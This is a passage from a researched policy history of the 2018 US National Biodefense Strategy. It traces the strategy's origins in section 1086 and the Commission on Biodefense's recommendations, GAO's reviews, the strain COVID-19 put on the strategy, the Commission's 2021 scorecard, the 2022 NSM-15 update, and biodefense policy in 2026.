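Much of the overlap follows from section 1086, which had already fixed the strategy's scope, implementation plan and review schedule. The memorandum directs agencies to act consistently with that section, and an annex to the strategy reprints its text. To the extent that the Blueprint shaped those requirements, it shaped the strategy indirectly, without the administration having to consult the Blueprint again.

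The law, however, contains nothing like the budget cycle, whereas Recommendation 4 lists much the same steps in the same order. The cycle is therefore the most likely case of the commission directly influencing the executive branch.

Even so, officials could have found the idea elsewhere. Since 2011, GAO had been calling for a strategy and lasting leadership so that the government could assess its resources and set priorities across agencies. OMB had also compiled a yearly summary of homeland security spending for many years, which included some biodefense. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense mentioned this summary in its February 2018 report because Congress had recently stopped requiring it and the Commission wanted it back.

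The memorandum's wording doesn't show whether the Commission directly influenced it. Nothing in it matches the Blueprint as closely as section 1086 does, and the memorandum's list of biodefense activities omits deterrence and attribution. "Biodefense Coordination Team" sounds like the Commission's "Biodefense Coordination Council," but these are ordinary words for a group that coordinates biodefense. The February 2018 report seems to have had little effect on the memorandum, since the memorandum has no deputy assistant for biodefense, five-year plan or integrated request to Congress. Any direct influence more likely came from the Blueprint.

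The drafting process also suggests that the strategy had several sources. Officials told GAO that the four departments named in the law were the main drafters, but that they invited every agency with a stake in biodefense to take part. Officials at most of the eight Steering Committee agencies said the drafters deliberately reflected the agencies' existing priorities or policies, which probably explains why so many of the activities are broad. All eight agencies also described efforts to involve partners outside the federal government, and those partners could have included the Commission.

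In the White House statement, Trump said that the strategy built on lessons from the 2001 anthrax attacks, the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Neither the statement nor the memorandum mentions the Commission. These events help explain why a government would want one strategy for both attacks and natural outbreaks, but they don't explain a yearly cycle of data requests and budget guidance. The Commission had also drawn on the same three events, so they are not a fully separate explanation.

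Obama's council of science advisers is another possible source. In the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense's *Incremental Progress Not Enough to Handle Biological Emergencies Let Alone Catastrophic Events*, Lieberman said that the council's November 2016 letter to the President made recommendations identical to or consistent with the Commission's. This agreement supports the Commission's advice but makes it harder to trace, since officials could have gotten it from either body.

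The most obvious personal link is Kadlec, whose HHS office would lead the Coordination Team. In *Evolution of U.S. Biodefense Policy*, a talk at a 2019 government summit on biodefense, he called the strategy a "capstone document" after years of "imperfect incrementalism." He said the 2004 directive dealt only with deliberate attacks, a later strategy only with pandemic influenza, and Obama's directive mainly with prevention. This is close to the Commission's diagnosis, but Kadlec did not mention the Commission. He credited a series of presidents, including Trump for some remarks on bioterrorism published in 2000, and said the strategy had been drafted by Hillary Carter, by then a senior policy adviser to the White House homeland security adviser.

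Kadlec's silence about the Commission is not strong evidence against its influence, since an official at a government event has good reason to credit the President. His having worked for both the Commission and HHS is not strong evidence of influence either. He worked on biodefense at the White House from 2002 to 2005 and led the assessment behind the 2004 policy, according to a biography in a hearing record (U.S. House of Representatives, 2014). He could have brought the same ideas first to the Commission and later to HHS, in which case the resemblance would partly reflect his influence on both. He had also left the Commission's staff before it finished the Blueprint, and the memorandum put HHS in the lead, although the Commission had wanted the Vice President to lead.

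## How the Commission and GAO judged the implementation

The 2018 memorandum put the health secretary in charge of the yearly cycle of reports and budget guidance, although the Commission had warned in 2015 against letting a department lead. Both the Commission and GAO monitored the first cycle, which was unfinished when COVID-19 reached the United States.

### Early praise and first complaints

On the day of the release, the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2018), as the Commission was still called, applauded the strategy as "a crucial step forward." Ridge traced it directly to the panel, saying that the panel had called for a strategy, Congress had agreed and required one, Obama had signed the law, and Trump's administration had produced it. His order of events is correct, but he left out GAO and the others who had asked for a strategy.

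Ridge also said the White House had "made a great start" with the implementation plan. He now wanted it to assign each element to a specific department and set timelines. The memorandum's deadline for proposing these details was in mid-January 2019.

That work was still unfinished on June 26, 2019, when Asha George, the Commission's executive director, testified to a House Oversight subcommittee. In her written statement, she called the strategy's goals and objectives "only the beginning of an implementation plan." She blamed the choice of HHS as leader, because it could not even make other departments hand over information. She also doubted that the national security adviser had enough power to direct the whole government, and the Commission still wanted the Vice President to lead.

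The first Biodefense Assessment, the analysis of gaps and overlaps that the memorandum required, was already late. It had been due on June 15, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021). HHS had given agencies until May to send their data, about two months later than the memorandum's timetable implied. HHS's lack of authority contributed to the delay, and officials told GAO that the government shutdown that began in December 2018 had also slowed them.

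### GAO's review of the first year

In March 2019, GAO told congressional committees that the strategy and its associated plans generally addressed most of what the law required. Its full report, published on February 19, 2020, examined whether the new arrangements would let agencies manage biodefense jointly. GAO did not produce the analysis of resource gaps that section 1086 required, and the Commission later complained about this. GAO may have had little choice, since the agencies' first count of their resources was incomplete.

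GAO interviewed officials at the eight Steering Committee agencies in two rounds and spoke to OMB staff. It could not interview the National Security Council's experts, so its account mostly reflects the agencies' view.

Officials at six agencies called the process for finding gaps somewhat well designed, and officials at the other two called it very well designed. Officials at three agencies thought the strategy could succeed where earlier efforts had failed, because its priorities would drive budgets.

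Agencies struggled to calculate their biodefense spending. One had to bring in staff from its comptroller's office because its policy managers could not work out the costs. At another, nobody worked on the data full time. Officials at four agencies said it was difficult to estimate biodefense spending where the budget had no line for it, the same problem the Commission had met in 2015. Some officials worried that later years would use these first figures as a baseline, and warned of "garbage in, garbage out."

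GAO was more concerned about what would happen after the agencies handed over their data. Officials at four of the eight agencies did not know how the Coordination Team would use the data to find gaps and set priorities. Officials at four were reluctant to move resources away from their core missions, and officials at four said the Steering Committee had no authority over how agencies spent their money. Only one agency thought the governing bodies were well placed to assign new responsibilities. When GAO asked HHS how the agencies would make joint decisions, HHS pointed to the National Security Council's existing process, but GAO found no specific steps in it for shifting resources between agencies.

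These findings support the Commission's objection to putting HHS in charge. But GAO also found delays inside the White House, which the Commission's argument does not explain. Officials at two agencies said turnover among National Security Council staff had caused a "lapse in momentum." As of January 2020, a year after the deadline, those staff had not approved the metrics, milestones and responsibilities. Moving leadership to the White House would not have been enough unless somebody there had the time to do the work.

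GAO made four recommendations to the health secretary:

- a plan for managing the change in how agencies work together
- written methods for analyzing the data, including state, local and private capabilities
- a plan for staffing and funding the Coordination Team
- written processes and roles for making and enforcing joint decisions

HHS agreed with all four of GAO's recommendations. It said it would survey agencies after each year's data collection and that charters for the Coordination Team were awaiting the Steering Committee's approval. It had also asked Congress for $5 million for fiscal 2020 to administer the strategy, but Congress did not provide the money. HHS and GAO disagreed about analyzing resources outside the federal government. HHS said the memorandum did not formally require that analysis.

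Three other agencies, including the State Department, commented on the limits of the two bodies' authority or the difficulty of reaching consensus. GAO called for clearer procedures, whereas the Commission wanted a more powerful person in charge.

GAO has since closed all four recommendations, but counts only the last as implemented. In August 2020 the Coordination Team adopted a method in which its members proposed priorities, discussed them and took a weighted vote. This gave the agencies a way to choose priorities, but a vote could not force any of them to give up money. GAO closed the other three recommendations as no longer valid because the Coordination Team did not exist after 2022.

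### What COVID-19 tested

President Trump convened a Coronavirus Task Force on January 27, 2020, instead of using the Biodefense Steering Committee that the White House had created 16 months earlier. The health secretary, who chaired the committee, also led the task force at first. On February 26, a week after GAO published its review, Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge of the response.

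The 2018 arrangements were mainly for yearly planning, so the new task force is not strong evidence that they had failed. The budget cycle is a fairer test, and it was far behind schedule. OMB staff had told GAO that fiscal 2022 would be the first budget to use the joint guidance on priorities. HHS released a public summary of the first assessment in September 2020, but the Steering Committee did not send the full version to the national security adviser and OMB until December, 18 months late. Agencies normally submit their budget requests in September. The August voting method may have produced some priorities in time for those requests, but the cycle could not have improved readiness for a pandemic already under way.

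The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense concluded that the stalled strategy had proved it right, and that only the White House could direct the whole government. It also asserted that its recommendations would have "greatly assisted" in preventing COVID-19 from becoming a pandemic. That claim is hard to support because the virus emerged abroad. In the same report, the Commission conceded that nobody will ever know what difference full implementation of the strategy would have made in 2020.

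The pandemic also complicates the case for Recommendation 1. Vice President Pence led the response from late February, yet the Commission called the federal response "often disorganized and contradictory." The Commission's explanation is that Pence was responsible only for COVID-19 and received no additional authority over the White House councils involved. That is reasonable, since the Commission had proposed a permanent role that would begin before a crisis, but it also means that Pence's appointment did not test the proposal.

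GAO looked for older causes in *Biodefense* (2021). It found that federal agencies had held 74 joint exercises for biological incidents from 2009 through 2019 but did not routinely study the results together to find recurring problems. GAO made four recommendations to each of four departments and asked all of them to work through the Steering Committee. It later closed all 16 as no longer valid because the committee had ceased to exist. GAO's testimony the next year, *Biodefense* (2022), also cited inconsistent federal guidance and a lack of transparency about supplies in the national stockpile.

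### The Commission's 2021 scorecard

In 2015 the Commission said the government could carry out all 33 of its recommendations within five years. In March 2021 the Commission assessed progress on the 87 action items under those recommendations, using information current as of January. It counted three as completed, 56 as partly completed and 22 as not acted on. The other six were emergency measures for COVID-19 that might not last.

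None of the three completed items belonged to Recommendation 3, the call for a strategy.

| Action item | Score | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3a. Collect all biodefense policies | Partial | The National Security Council got input from 17 departments and agencies, but not from all those involved |
| 3b. List the requirements in them | Partial | The White House had identified requirements in several policies but not assigned them to the strategy's goals |
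| 3c. Review past spending | Partial | OMB had started an analysis before the release |
| 3d. Write the strategy and plan | Partial | The plan had no assigned responsibilities, timelines or milestones |
| 3e. GAO analysis of gaps | Partial | GAO did not assess gaps in resources |
| 3f. Review every four years | No action | Congress had not required it, and the executive branch had shown no interest |

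This seems inconsistent with the introduction to the same report, where the Commission says the White House "implemented one of the key recommendations" by creating the strategy. In the scorecard, the Commission did not treat creating a strategy as enough. The Commission also thought less of the implementation plan than it had before. Ridge called the plan a great start in 2018, but the Commission now called it "modest" because the White House had never added the details he asked for.

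The Commission judged its own recommendations, and did so inconsistently. It scored the yearly request for data (item 4a) as completed, although it had wanted OMB to run the request and the memorandum gave the job to HHS. It counted budget authority for the Vice President (item 1b) as an emergency measure, but its explanation describes no such authority. It was strict on item 3f, because section 1086 already required a review every two years but the Commission wanted a broader one covering every relevant department. The totals are therefore only a rough guide, though the low number of completed items is believable because the Commission had little reason to understate its own success.

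The Commission also changed its recommendation for who should lead biodefense in the White House. It acknowledged that neither Obama nor Trump had wanted to put the Vice President permanently in charge, and that the National Security Council "may be the second best choice." It now proposed a deputy national security adviser for biodefense, with two supporting directorates and the Vice President overseeing the work. Biden had already restored the directorate for global health security and biodefense that the Trump administration had eliminated.

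Congress had meanwhile acted on two of the complaints. The NDAA for fiscal 2021 required departments to update the implementation plan with roles, responsibilities and short-, medium- and long-term goals. It also permanently required a biodefense budget analysis and a yearly biodefense budget for Congress, much as Recommendation 4 had proposed. Congress had asked for such an analysis in reports accompanying the fiscal 2019 and 2020 spending laws, but OMB had released neither analysis when the Commission published its scorecard.

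### The 2022 strategy

The Biden administration updated the 2018 strategy in October 2022 with the *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan*. The update still covered natural, accidental and deliberate threats together, and it added pandemic preparedness and global health security to the title.

The main change was in leadership. National Security Memorandum 15 (NSM-15), which Biden signed with the strategy, put coordination across agencies under the national security adviser, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Departments had to prioritize biodefense in their budgets and practice their response to biological incidents. The Steering Committee and the Coordination Team disappeared. HHS told GAO that collecting data from agencies would take fewer resources under NSM-15, a change informed by the Coordination Team's experience.

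This met the Commission's main objection to the 2018 memorandum. But it was only the Commission's second choice, and in 2019 George had questioned whether a national security adviser could direct the government on such a broad subject. GAO thought the change in structure underscored the need for leadership that lasts from one administration to the next.

The Commission has claimed some credit for White House actions in this period, but in general terms. In the acknowledgments to a later report, it thanked White House and congressional staff for "taking up many of our previous recommendations," including in executive orders and presidential directives, but did not name NSM-15. In a set of proposed congressional hearings, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2024) described both the 2018 and 2022 strategies as required by the NDAA for fiscal 2017, which would make the Commission's influence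 on the second strategy indirect.

The hearings accompanied the 2024 edition of the Commission's Blueprint, which contained 36 recommendations and 185 action items. The call for a strategy moved up to Recommendation 2, and its wording changed from "develop, implement, and update" to "implement, maintain, and update." The Commission wanted Congress to examine how well agencies were carrying out the strategy and how additions such as global health security should fit into it.

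### The strategy in 2026

The second Trump administration does not appear to have replaced the 2022 strategy, but it has cut much of the staff and funding needed to carry it out. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (*The Philadelphia Inquirer*, 2026) cites former officials who said that as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term. Cuts early in Trump's second term depleted that expertise. By August 2026 the White House was trying to strengthen biodefenses again, partly because officials feared that AI could make it easier to create deadly pathogens. If NSM-15 still applies, the national security adviser is formally in charge of coordination.

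In February 2026, a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calculated that the President's budget request for fiscal 2026 would cut about $3.4 billion from the $30.3 billion in biodefense funding (Friedrichs et al., *American Biodefense*, 2026). That total is five times the Commission's 2015 estimate, probably because the definition of biodefense was broader and funding had grown. The working group also wrote that every administration since 1996 had published a strategy or plan for biological threats, but that Congress had never fully funded one and no administration had fully implemented one.

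The CSIS group used the 2018 strategy rather than the newer one as its framework, perhaps because a Trump administration would be more willing to accept its own document. Its first recommendation is a White House Office of Biopreparedness within the National Security Council that could integrate agencies' biodefense budgets and would have to give Congress a single investment plan. Apart from the Vice President's role, this is close to what the Commission had been requesting since 2015.

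In *U.S. Biopreparedness Needs Direction, But Does This Study Provide It?*, Mauroni criticizes the CSIS group for using "the wrong definitions" by treating disease outbreaks, deliberate attacks and laboratory accidents as one category. This objection applies equally to the Commission and both strategies, which start from the same broad definition. Mauroni also sees little desire in Congress to change anything.

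The Commission has moved to the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, and continues to hold meetings. Participants in its meeting at the University of Michigan on April 10, 2026, called for better coordination and stable support for public health, according to the Ford School's *National biodefense leaders call for coordination and stable public health support* (2026). After a June meeting on AI, the Commission added AI to the 15 technology priorities it had set in 2021. In September, the Atlantic Council published *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026), which urges Trump to restore the White House's capacity for biodefense and update the national strategies.
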